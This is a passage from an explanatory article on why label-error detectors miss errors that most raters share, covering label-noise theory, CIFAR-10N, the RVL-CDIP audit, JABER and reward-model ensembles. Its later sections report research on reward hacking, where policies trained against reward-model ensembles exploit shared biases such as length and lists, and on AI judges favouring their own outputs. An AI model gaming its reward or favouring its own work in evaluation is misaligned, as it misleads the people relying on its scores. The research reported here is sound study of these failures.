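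The theorem also limits detectors. In a two-class dataset, flipping every wrong label restores the true labels. A detector that always found the wrong labels would therefore let someone learn the best classifier from enough data, which the theorem rules out.

Im and Grigas also prove an upper limit of 3ρ on the excess error rate of ordinary training on the observed labels, given enough data. Since both limits are proportional to ρ, they conclude that more elaborate methods, such as correcting the labels, are unnecessary unless one makes further assumptions. But the upper limit is 48 times the lower one, so one method could still do much better than another. The lower limit also describes the worst case. It means that no method succeeds on every dataset, but the proof doesn't show how often real datasets resemble the ones it uses.

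Other researchers describe the same problem with a transition matrix, T(x), which lists the probability of every observed label for each true class of item x. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states that T(x) is unidentifiable under instance-dependent noise, meaning that different matrices fit the same data equally well. It proposes assuming that similar items have similar matrices, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking items in the same way. A method can then pool similar items to estimate their error rates. But this assumption alone can't show whether the 100 unusual items are all labeled correctly or all mislabeled, because they share the same error rate in either case.

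### Assumptions that break the tie

A detector can choose between the two explanations only with an assumption about the true labels or the errors. A common one is a limit on the error rate, which *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists among the assumptions that existing methods rely on. If raters mislabel every kind of item less than half the time, and each item has one true label out of two, then the more common label for each kind is the true one. Similarly, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under mild conditions on the noise, the best classifier for the observed labels is also the best for the true labels when the chance of an error depends on the item but not on its class. Such assumptions may be reasonable for blurred photographs, where raters are often unsure but still right more often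 than wrong, but they can't help a detector find shared errors because they rule those errors out.

A more useful assumption is that the true rule is simple. Suppose the model in the example can separate A from B but is too simple to treat the 100 unusual items differently from the other 400 B items. Of these 500 items, 360 have the label B, so the model gives all 500 a probability of 0.72 for B. The threshold for B is now about 0.64, so the detector counts all 500 as B and flags all 190 errors in the dataset, including those that a more capable model missed. But if the unusual items really belonged to A, the detector would flag the same 190 labels with this model, and 100 of those labels would be correct.

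The assumption is plausible when the criterion is known and ignores the feature that misleads raters. For example, a crossbar may mislead raters, but it doesn't affect whether a digit is a seven. The assumption is much less plausible when the raters' shortcut is simpler than the criterion. "Choose the longer answer" is a simpler rule than "choose the answer with the correct facts", so a model restricted to simple rules would be more likely to learn the raters' shortcut than the correct criterion.

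A small error region can have a similar effect. If only 10 of the 50 neighbours used by a K-nearest-neighbours classifier have the shared error, the 40 correct labels outvote them. This is plausible when a mistake affects a few items that closely resemble many correctly labelled ones, such as near-identical photographs from one camera, but not for a bias towards longer answers, which could affect a large share of all comparisons. Outvoting can also cause correct labels on rare items to be flagged. If a collection of bird photographs contains ten black swans among hundreds of black geese, a method that averages over wide neighbourhoods may flag the ten correct "swan" labels.

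Errors are also easier to detect when the model isn't given the feature that goes with them. Suppose a fault in the labelling software swapped two buttons for one afternoon. Every label from that afternoon is wrong, but a model given only the photographs, and not the time, can't predict which labels those are. A detector can therefore find the errors as it would find random noise.

One of Vorontsov and Kadoury's experiments may be an example. They removed the left half of every tumour from the training annotations. A network that copied this mistake exactly would have lost about a third of its score, since a perfect outline of half a tumour scores 0.67 on their measure of overlap. The networks they trained lost only 5% to 8%, possibly because tissue on the left of a tumour looks like tissue on the right, so the networks couldn't easily learn which part the annotations left out.

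The assumption that the features behind an error are hidden from the model is plausible when the cause lies in the labelling process and leaves no mark on the item. It is hard to defend when the model receives the same text or picture that misled the raters. Any model that reads an answer, for instance, has access to its length. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides an item's features into those that determine its true label and those that contribute to errors, and proves that a form of the transition matrix becomes identifiable if a method can recover the second group. The missing crossbar on the uncrossed sevens is in the second group, but someone who saw only the digits and their labels might reasonably conclude that a missing crossbar makes a digit a one.

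Evidence from outside the dataset can replace these assumptions. According to *InstanT* (2023), three informative labels for the same item are necessary and sufficient to identify its transition matrix. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) reports that correcting a model's bias is almost impossible without any reference, but that a single correctly annotated image was enough for its task. A model that has learned the task from other data could also provide this evidence.

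### An experiment with biased readers

Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, asked whether a model could overcome the biases of the people who label medical images. They took 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half normal and half showing pneumonia, changed some of the labels, and trained a neural network to tell the two classes apart. For random errors, they changed between 5% and 25% of the labels in each class. For systematic errors, they changed between 10% and 50% of the labels in only one class, to mimic readers who either reported pneumonia where there was none or missed it where it was present. Because the classes were the same size, the total share of wrong labels was the same for both kinds of error.

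They measured the results by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. For every percentage point of wrong labels, AUC fell by 0.0043 with random errors, 0.0050 with false reports of pneumonia and 0.0045 with missed cases. These rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.74).

The results from Hibi and colleagues don't show that networks resist shared errors as well as random ones, because the team chose the labels to change at random within each class, without regard to what the X-rays showed. Their systematic errors are therefore class-conditional noise, and the formula from Im and Grigas predicts little difference between the random and systematic conditions for such noise. At the highest error level, the error rates for the two classes were 25% and 25% in the random condition, and 50% and zero in the systematic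 ones. The rates sum to 50% in every case, so the gap between the classes would be the same and an ideal model would rank the images equally well.

Hibi and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a penalty for giving different predictions for two randomly flipped copies of the same X-ray. This raised AUC from 65–79% to 75–84%. The slope was now 0.0006 for random errors, 0.0012 for missed cases and 0.0037 for false reports, but these differences weren't significant either (p = 0.18). With only five runs per condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

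The penalty is unlikely to help with a shared error. If readers always mistake a certain shadow for pneumonia, the model will predict pneumonia for both copies of the X-ray and incur no penalty. Hibi and colleagues didn't test this case, but they write that when all readers share a bias, it is "near impossible" to correct the labels, and the model will be accurate but biased. They recommend asking readers to agree on labels for a small sample and testing the model against those. This would reveal the biases of individual readers, but the agreed labels would still contain any bias that all the readers share.

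### Human mistakes in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied mistakes that people made without prompting. They created CIFAR-10N by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each photograph, and all three agreed on 60% of them. Individual workers' labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and majority-vote labels were wrong 9% of the time. The researchers also built a "worst" set by choosing a wrong label whenever at least one worker had given one, and 40% of the labels in that set were wrong. For CIFAR-100N, one worker sorted each photograph into one of 100 classes, and 40% of these labels were wrong.

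The researchers first tested whether the workers' errors depended on the photographs. They grouped the images of each true class into five clusters by appearance and compared how the workers mislabelled each cluster. They did the same for synthetic labels that confused each pair of classes at the same rate as the workers did. Under class-conditional noise, where errors depend only on the true class, the clusters of a class should have roughly the same pattern of errors. This held for the synthetic labels but not the human ones, and the difference was far too large to be chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). Human errors in this dataset are therefore instance-dependent. The test doesn't show that most workers were wrong about any cluster, so it is not evidence of shared errors.

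Wei and colleagues then trained the same network on each kind of noise. The table gives its accuracy on the original test images, with the figures for synthetic errors calculated from the differences that they report:

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker (first set) | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
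| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy. Synthetic errors in 9% of labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the same share of human errors lowered it by about five. Each class was mislabelled as each other class at the same rate in both sets, so the difference must come from which photographs the workers mislabelled. A network can learn human mistakes more easily because they fall on images that look misleading. On CIFAR-100N the gap was much smaller, at 1.2 points, although synthetic errors alone reduced accuracy there by about 20 points.

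Wei and colleagues also found that the network more often assigned mislabeled training images to a wrong class with a probability above 0.95 when the label errors were human than when they were synthetic. Because the network had trained on these images, the result bears more directly on detectors that follow the loss during training than on confident learning.

Some training methods did about as well with human errors as with synthetic ones. DivideMix, which keeps the labels that are probably correct and treats the other examples as unlabelled, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst set, only 0.3 points below its result with synthetic errors. ELR did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones on every CIFAR-10N set. These results suggest that most mistakes in CIFAR-10N are not shared errors. If most workers had mislabelled large, recognisable groups of photographs, a method that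 relied on the labels alone would have had trouble reaching such accuracy. However, the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that methods which select probably correct examples can do considerably worse under instance-dependent noise, because they confuse correct and wrong labels.

CIFAR-100N comes closer to the problem of shared errors. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. The first theorem for confident learning requires the correct label to be more common than any particular wrong label, so it doesn't cover these classes even if the errors within them are random. Workers also used the label "man" more than 750 times, although only 500 photographs officially belong to that class. Some of the extra labels went to pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish". A model trained on the workers'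 labels could learn to call these pictures "man", and a detector would then accept the label. These pictures do contain a man, so the workers hadn't misread them, but CIFAR-100 allows only one label per picture.

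## Does it help to add more raters or more models?

Adding raters or models helps find the mistakes that raters make separately. Neither exposes a mistake that they all make, because these methods rely on disagreement, and a fully shared error produces none. Many real biases mislead only some raters, though, and extra labels can be very useful for finding those.

### Disagreement as evidence

If a dataset keeps every rater's label, a simple detector ranks the items by the entropy of the votes:

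H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of raters who chose label j. The entropy is zero when all the raters agree. With two labels, it reaches its maximum of 1 when the raters split evenly.

Related detectors work on text where each occurrence of a word has only one label. Klie and colleagues describe one method that calculates the entropy of all the labels a word has received across a collection, and another that compares a word's labels wherever it appears in the same context. In CoNLL-2003, for example, "Wimbledon" is labeled as a place in the body of one article and as "miscellaneous" in its headline. Comparing the two occurrences can catch this inconsistency. If the annotators had chosen the same wrong label both times, the entropy would have been zero.

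### Five raters

Suppose five raters choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right on 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of items and all five are wrong on 0.2⁵ = 0.03%, so a unanimous answer is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that 5% of the items mislead all five raters, who behave as before on the rest. Out of 10,000 items, the raters all give the same wrong answer on the 500 misleading ones. The other 9,500 produce about 3,113 unanimous correct answers and 3 unanimous wrong ones. A unanimous answer is now wrong 503 times out of 3,616, or about 14% of the time, and all but three of those errors are shared.

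The misleading items lower each rater's overall accuracy to 76%. Even if the raters were accurate enough on the other items to keep their overall accuracy at 80%, a unanimous answer would still be wrong about 11% of the time.

The table shows how often the majority label is wrong for each split of the votes:

| Votes | Entropy | Wrong if errors are independent | Wrong if 5% of items mislead everyone |
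|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 14% |

Entropy ranks an item with one dissenting vote as more suspicious than a unanimous one, but the unanimous label is now about nine times as likely to be wrong. Someone who checked all 6,384 disputed items would find about 547 wrong majority labels and miss the 503 wrong labels on which the raters agreed.

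A larger panel makes unanimous answers less reliable. Twenty independent raters with 80% accuracy would all be right on only about 110 of the 9,500 ordinary items but all wrong on the 500 misleading ones, so about 82% of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

Disagreement among raters is much better at revealing a bias that misleads only some of them. If each of five raters independently chose the weaker document 56% of the time, as the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* did once it was longer, they would disagree on about 93% of such pairs. At 90%, they would disagree on 41%, and at 99%, on only 5%. The votes can therefore expose a moderate bias as a cluster of disputed items, but they don't show which side is right, and when nine in ten raters make the mistake, the dissenters are usually correct.

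Discarding disputed items can make this worse. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests a method that trains a language model on scores from several AI judges and drops the responses on which the judges disagree most. The paper warns that this filter could remove cases where only one judge catches a safety problem, and that combining judges doesn't eliminate their shared biases.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

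A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, instead estimates how accurate each rater is. It gives each rater a table of error rates, with an entry πₖ(j, l) for the probability that rater k chooses label l when the true label is j. Neither the true labels nor the error rates are known at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn:

1. It takes the majority label of each item as a provisional true label.
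2. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing that rater's labels with the provisional ones.
3. It uses those error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, using the new probabilities, until the estimates settle.

The third step uses the formula

P(true label j | all votes) ∝ pⱼ × Πₖ πₖ(j, lₖ)

where pⱼ is the share of items in class j and lₖ is rater k's vote. With two equally common classes, a vote from a rater who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds for a label by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A vote from a rater who is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19, so that rater outweighs two of the others, whose votes together multiply the odds by 16.

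Multiplying the odds from each rater's vote is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true class. Under that assumption, five unanimous votes from raters with 80% accuracy give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that the label is correct. If 5% of items are misleading, the actual odds are about 6 to 1.

Shared errors also distort the estimates of each rater's accuracy. Suppose a specialist joins the five raters and is right 95% of the time, even on the items that mislead the others. On those items, the algorithm takes the wrong consensus as the truth and counts the specialist's correct answers as mistakes. If it labels the remaining items correctly, it will estimate the specialist's accuracy at about 90% instead of 95%, and the other raters' accuracy at 81% instead of 76%. When the specialist disagrees with the other five on a misleading item, the estimated odds still favour the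 wrong label by roughly 150 to 1.

### What three labels per item make possible

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) asked in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* how many labels per item a method needs to recover the raters' error rates without true labels. They let the error rates vary by item, so their result covers instance-dependent noise.

One label per item is generally not enough, because different true labels can produce the same observed ones, as in the earlier argument about two datasets. Two labels per item still leave some cases that a method can't tell apart. For two classes, there are three unknowns: the share of items that are truly positive, the error rate for positives and the error rate for negatives. If the raters are interchangeable, one label gives one observable frequency, two labels give two, and three labels give three. The following two cases match until the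 third label:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that are truly positive | 50% | 80% |
| Positives that a rater mislabels | 10% | 25% |
| Negatives that a rater mislabels | 30% | 0% |
| First label is positive | 60% | 60% |
| First two labels are both positive | 45% | 45% |
| All three labels are positive | 37.8% | 33.8% |

Liu and colleagues proved that, for any number of classes, three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates if the labels are informative, independent given the item and its true label, and subject to the same error rates. Labels are informative if the rows of the table of error rates are linearly independent. With two classes, this means that the probability of each answer depends on the true label.

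The proof uses Joseph Kruskal's 1970s result on recovering a hidden variable from several observed ones. For three observations and K classes, his condition is that the observations' scores sum to at least 2K + 2. Three informative labels meet this condition whenever there are two or more classes, because each has a score of K and 3K is then at least 2K + 2.

This result is strong because it needs no trusted labels and doesn't assume that errors depend only on the class. But it identifies the error rates only up to a swap of the class names. Suppose raters independently read 90% of uncrossed sevens as ones. All three labels will be "one" 73% of the time, which is also what would happen if the digits were ones and raters misread 10% of them. With more labels, we could estimate the 90% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is true. People usually choose by assuming that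 raters are right more often than wrong, which is false for a shared error.

The other conditions can fail too. If raters answer "one" just as often when the digit is an uncrossed seven as when it is a one that looks similar, the labels aren't informative and adding more won't help. If a method pools misleading items with ordinary ones, the labels are no longer independent. In the five-rater example with misleading items, a rater is wrong on 24% of all items, but on 37% of the items that any given other rater got wrong. A method that assumes independence therefore gives the raters' agreement too much weight.

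Many datasets have only one label per item, and Liu and colleagues discuss ways to find substitutes for the other two. One is to borrow the labels of the two most similar items, assuming that all three have the same true label. In tests they cite, this held for more than 99% of items when a model trained on clean labels measured the similarity, and typically for around 80% or more when the model was trained on noisy labels. But the nearest neighbours of an uncrossed seven are likely to be other uncrossed sevens. They have the same true label, as the method requires, and raters misread them in the same way.

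Item features can also stand in for extra labels. For a group of items with the same error rates, one informative label is enough if the items also have at least K informative features that are independent of each other once the true class is known, where K is the number of classes. If the dataset mixes G groups and nobody knows which item belongs to which, the requirement rises to 2GK − 1 features. With two classes and two groups, such as ordinary and misleading items, that means seven features.

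Liu and colleagues tested whether better features improve estimates of label-error rates, using CIFAR-10 with artificial instance-dependent noise in 40% of labels. The estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points when the features came from a model trained on the noisy labels, and by 2.9 or 2.5 points when they came from one of two models trained on the images without labels. This suggests that evidence from outside the labels can help. However, the researchers measured error rates averaged over whole classes and didn't test a mistake shared by most raters.

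Methods for datasets with one label per item often avoid the problem by assuming class-conditional noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes this assumption as standard and says it has worked in practice even where noise may vary between items. The paper's method also assumes that each label is more common among items that truly belong to its class than among items of any other class.

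### Including the shared bias in the model

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a shared bias as a possible explanation for agreement, in datasets with two possible labels. It starts with a label from a person or an AI system. It can then accept the label, ask another reviewer whether the label is right, obtain a new label, send the item to a more reliable arbiter, or leave the item unresolved. Each review, new label or arbitration carries a penalty, and so does a wrong or missing final label.

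JABER keeps a probability for every combination of two unknowns: whether the current label is correct, and whether a bias is affecting the reviewers. For one bias that favours the current label, such as a preference for the longer answer, the probability that a reviewer supports the label is

σ(w + ud) if the label is correct

σ(−w + ud) if the label is wrong

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number w measures how well reviewers can tell right from wrong, d measures the strength of the bias, and u is 1 if the bias is active and 0 if it isn't. If w is 1.39, unbiased reviewers are right 80% of the time, like the raters in the earlier example. With a bias twice as strong, at 2.77, the probabilities are:

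| Current label | Support without the bias | Support with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong | 20% | 80% |

A wrong label with the bias receives exactly as much support as a correct label without it.

Now suppose that the label is wrong, the bias is active, and someone combines the reviews as if they were independent. Ten reviews will on average produce eight votes for the label and two against it. Each vote for the label multiplies the odds by four and each vote against divides them by four, so even odds become 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1 in favour of the wrong label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that whenever d is greater than w, meaning that more than half of the reviewers support the wrong label, this updating approaches certainty in the wrong label as the number of reviews grows.

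Allowing for the bias prevents this false certainty, but it doesn't always reveal the truth. When d = 2w, as in the table, the two explanations with 80% support predict the same reviews. No number of reviews can change their relative odds, and the probability that the label is correct approaches

b(1 − ρ) / [b(1 − ρ) + (1 − b)ρ]

where b is the initial probability that the label is correct and ρ is the initial probability that the bias is active. If b is 70% and ρ is 30%, the probability rises to about 84% and stays there. If ρ is 60%, the probability falls to about 61%, even though most reviewers support the label.

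An exact match is unlikely, but a near match causes almost the same difficulty. Suppose that reviewers support a correct label 80% of the time, and a wrong label 75% of the time when a bias is active. It would take an average of about 400 reviews of a single item to shift the odds between these two explanations by a factor of 20. Telling them apart this way also requires knowing both percentages in advance.

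A new label can help where more reviews can't, but only if its source responds differently to the bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that, at the point where reviews are useless, a new label is informative on average if its source has a different ratio of bias to accuracy, d/w. A labeller that is 80% accurate and unaffected by the bias would agree with a correct label 80% of the time and with the biased wrong label only 20% of the time. A more accurate labeller whose bias was stronger in the same proportion would provide no information.

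### How well JABER works

The main gains reported for JABER come from simulations with a high penalty for errors. Across 25 settings with different strengths of bias, it reduced the expected loss by an average of 4.65% (range 0.6% to 13.2%) compared with a method that also allowed for shared bias but tracked the probabilities of bias and of a correct label separately, not in combination. In another simulation, planning several steps ahead reduced the expected loss by 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead. With a lower penalty, that reduction was 3.40%.

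The comparison with independent updating is more relevant to shared errors. In six simulated settings with a high penalty for errors, JABER's expected loss was about 2.5% to 11% lower than that of independent updating. In one of these settings, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for independent updating. When the penalty was lower, JABER sometimes accepted more wrong labels because further checks weren't worthwhile.

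These simulations favour JABER because the researchers generated the reviews from the model that JABER uses and supplied the correct parameters. They also tried two other formulas for the reviewers' probabilities, and JABER's expected loss was still 2.3% to 5.9% lower than that of the method with separate probabilities. They didn't test what happens when nobody has thought of the relevant bias.

An experiment with real language models used claims from FEVER, a dataset for checking facts against Wikipedia. The researchers calibrated JABER on 16 claims and tested it on 40 others, eight of which started with a wrong label. To create a shared bias, they gave the reviewers and the model that supplied new labels the same background account, which could be misleading. JABER made no errors, and independent updating made one. The method with separate probabilities also made none, and JABER's costs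 were only 2.67% lower than that method's.

One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book did come out that day, so the correct label was "refuted", but the background account gave the date as 22 September. A reviewer rejected the correct label and a second model replaced it with "supported". JABER estimated a probability of about 76% that the new label was correct and sent the claim to an arbiter, which looked for evidence independently and restored the correct label. The arbiter hadn't seen the misleading account, so the correction depended on a source without the shared bias.

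Yang, Liwang and colleagues also examined reviews from LLMBar, a dataset that compares the judgements of language models with human preferences. On its adversarial examples, later reviews supported a correct initial choice 68.8% of the time and a wrong one 68.5% of the time. Such reviews therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the first label is correct, and collecting them produced a higher loss than accepting that label. This is closer to a natural shared error than the FEVER experiment, since the researchers didn't plant the misleading information.

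Results differed on LLMJudge, where the task is to rate the relevance of search results. Later reviews supported correct labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so they helped to flag possible errors. But the replacement labels were wrong more often than the initial ones.

### Several models trained on the same labels

Models can cheaply supply many more votes than human raters, and ensemble detectors use those votes to flag labels. Liu and colleagues warn that artificial labels from several models are likely to depend on each other because the models are trained in similar ways. If the models all learn from the same observed labels, they also share the raters' mistakes.

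In the earlier example of a dataset with 100 unusual items, ten models could each train on a different random half of the data. If raters mislabelled 90 of the unusual items, each half will contain about 45 wrong labels and 5 correct ones for these items, so all ten models will learn the mistake. If raters mislabelled only 55, the balance will vary between the halves, and roughly one model in eight will train on more correct labels than wrong ones. The models' votes can therefore reveal a nearly even split among the raters, as the raters' own votes can, but the models will be almost unanimous on a strongly shared error.

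The best evidence that such models share errors comes from reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models by training it further on human judgements. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks, including chatbot answers and summaries of Reddit posts. The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

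When two of those reward models, built on different language models, each chose the best of 16 new responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Combining such models helped because they disagreed. A larger reward model rated the summary chosen by an ensemble of five above the original model's output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a summary chosen by a single reward model. When all five were built on the same language model, the figure was 87.3%.

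Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models to maximise the ensemble's score, and looked for habits that every reward model reinforced. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of the answers produced after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. Averaging the reward models' scores didn't prevent any of these changes because the models all rewarded the same features.

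Not all of these habits came from the raters' preferences. Lists were equally common in the chatbot answers that raters chose and those they rejected, so the reward models must have learned their preference for lists in another way. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction when the responses became unlike their training data. Length is a better example of a shared preference in the labels, since raters had chosen slightly longer summaries and training amplified the difference. The experiment shows that the models in an ensemble can all make the same error, but it didn't test whether the ensemble could find wrong labels in the preference data.

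Disagreement between models can also have little to do with the labels. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers separately on the same fixed language model and the same preference data, and their scores for identical responses still varied substantially. This variation comes from chance in training and would exist even if every label were correct. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found that choosing preference examples by disagreement within an ensemble was no better than choosing them at random, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

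### Why agreement between models can't measure a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, model j's error on a response is

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

where c is the error common to all the models and uⱼ is specific to one of them. If these parts are independent and there are J models, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

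expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

As with human raters, averaging reduces only the part of the error that is specific to each model. Disagreement also measures only that part, because the shared error, c, cancels when we compare two models' scores. If the shared and model-specific errors each have a variance of 1, moving from 4 models to 100 reduces the variance of the average error from 1.25 to 1.01. The expected disagreement rises from 0.75 to 0.99, although the shared error hasn't changed.

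Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't identify the shared part of the models' errors. If the true quality of some responses were higher and every model's error on them were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or a further assumption.

They summarise the value of an ensemble as the number of independent models that would reduce error by the same amount:

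effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. In a test with real reward models, four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

That estimate may be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab didn't know the true quality of the responses and used another reward model as the standard. They prove that random errors in such a standard look exactly like an error shared by every model in the ensemble. In a separate test on mathematics problems with known answers, averaging five models' scores raised the share of selected answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points over a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better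 than the plain average at choosing correct answers.

Averaging can remove a bias almost completely if the models lean in opposite directions. *CoEval* (2026) used four language models as judges and measured the correlation between a response's length and its score. One judge penalised length (−0.18) and another rewarded it (0.23). For the four judges together, the correlation was 0.01, and its 95% interval included zero. These biases weren't shared, so disagreement between the judges could also have revealed them.

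Averaging reward models trained on human preferences is less likely to cancel their length bias if the raters share that bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27 for reward models from two developers. Some of that correlation may be justified, because longer answers can be better, but averaging the two models' scores would not cancel it, because both correlations are positive. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines four reward models trained on the same preference dataset, adds that a model may amplify a modest association in the raters' choices.

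Judges trained on different data aren't necessarily independent either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined decisions by committees of judges from five model families about whether responses met specific requirements. Majority voting reduced the judges' tendency to favour their own outputs but didn't eliminate it, partly because several judges wrongly passed the same responses.

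## How much do detectors miss on real data?

Confident learning missed more than three quarters of the wrong labels in a large collection of scanned documents, one of the few datasets in which people have checked every label.

### An audit of 400,000 documents

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Researchers use it to compare programs that classify documents. The pages come from an archive of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach report a review of every label, which took seven undergraduate volunteers about two years. The dataset did not define its categories, so the auditors first wrote criteria for them. The volunteers then judged whether each page met the criteria for its label, and the project leader rechecked every page they rejected or were unsure about.

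About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all the pages in the dataset, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fit more than one. Pages wrongly given the same label often shared the same correct label. Of the 3,878 pages that the reviewers moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, and of the 2,129 moved out of "invoice", 87% were budgets.

Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 pages of the test set. The probabilities came from 11 models that had trained on the original labels of the training set. Some of the models read each page as an image, some as text, and some as both. A flag counted as correct if the reviewers had found the label wrong or couldn't settle whether it was right, which was the case for 4,719 pages, or 11.8%. The table shows six of the models:

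| Model | Accuracy on the original labels | Estimated error rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 88.7% | 3.4% | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| VGG-16 | 91.3% | 6.0% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 5.3% | 47.6% | 22.5% |
| DiT | 92.8% | 3.6% | 47.1% | 15.8% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 4.5% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

Across all 11 models, confident learning estimated that between 2.0% and 6.0% of the labels were wrong. It found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the 4,719 wrong labels, or about 1,080 at most, and between 39.7% and 57.1% of its flags were correct.

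The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest errors. We would expect this if a model that predicts a dataset's labels better also reproduces more of its mistakes. But the relationship is irregular, since BERT and LayoutLM were both more accurate than SqueezeNet and also found more errors.

A different cut-off would not have solved the problem. Three other filters in the same software package found 8.6% to 25.4% of the wrong labels. Flagging every page whose most probable category differed from its label found more, 23.5% to 38.4%, with precision of 38.3% to 53.3%. Checking the 4,719 pages ranked as having the most suspicious labels would have found 34.5% to 40.0% of the wrong labels.

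Confident learning was still much better than chance. Flags placed at random would be correct 11.8% of the time, and its precision was three to five times higher. Someone who checked the flagged pages would have fixed hundreds of real errors. Its estimate of the error rate was less useful because it was too low by a factor of two to six. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues had people check a sample of 1,000 training pages from each category, and their estimates were within one percentage point of the full review.

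### Which errors it missed

The results varied widely between categories. These figures are averages over the 11 models:

| Observed label | Recall | Precision | Share of labels that were wrong | Share of pages flagged | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 5.1% | 68.9% | 11.1% | 0.8% | 2,516 |
| Letter | 12.3% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 5.6% | 2,464 |
| Budget | 14.9% | 63.5% | 21.3% | 5.2% | 2,505 |
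| Specification | 36.0% | 37.2% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 2,472 |
| Presentation | 40.2% | 29.3% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 2,489 |

Nearly a third of the "letter" labels were wrong, but the detector found only about 93 of these roughly 756 errors. Among the emails, it flagged about 20 pages and found about 14 of 279 errors. A user who saw so few flags might reasonably conclude that the email category had almost no errors.

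Recall tended to be lower in categories with higher error rates. The rank correlation between the two across all 16 categories, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.57. This fits the explanation that models learn mistakes they see often. But the email category had the lowest recall despite a fairly typical error rate, so the error rate isn't the only factor.

About 85% of the wrong email labels in the full dataset were on pages that fit none of the 16 categories. Across the test set, the lack of a correct category made little difference to the share of errors that confident learning found, even though the method looks for a more plausible category. Depending on the model, it found 11.1% to 26.1% of the errors for which the reviewers could supply a correct category, and 10.3% to 22.3% of the others.

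Duplicate pages might also explain the detector's low recall. About 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set, such as the same form filled in with different details. If the copy has the same wrong label, the model has in effect been trained on that error, so its prediction is not truly out-of-sample. Of the wrong labels that the reviewers could correct, 48% were on pages with a near-copy, compared with 21% of the other wrong or unsettled labels. The detector found the two groups about equally often, so duplicates probably explain little of its low recall.

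### How many of these are shared errors?

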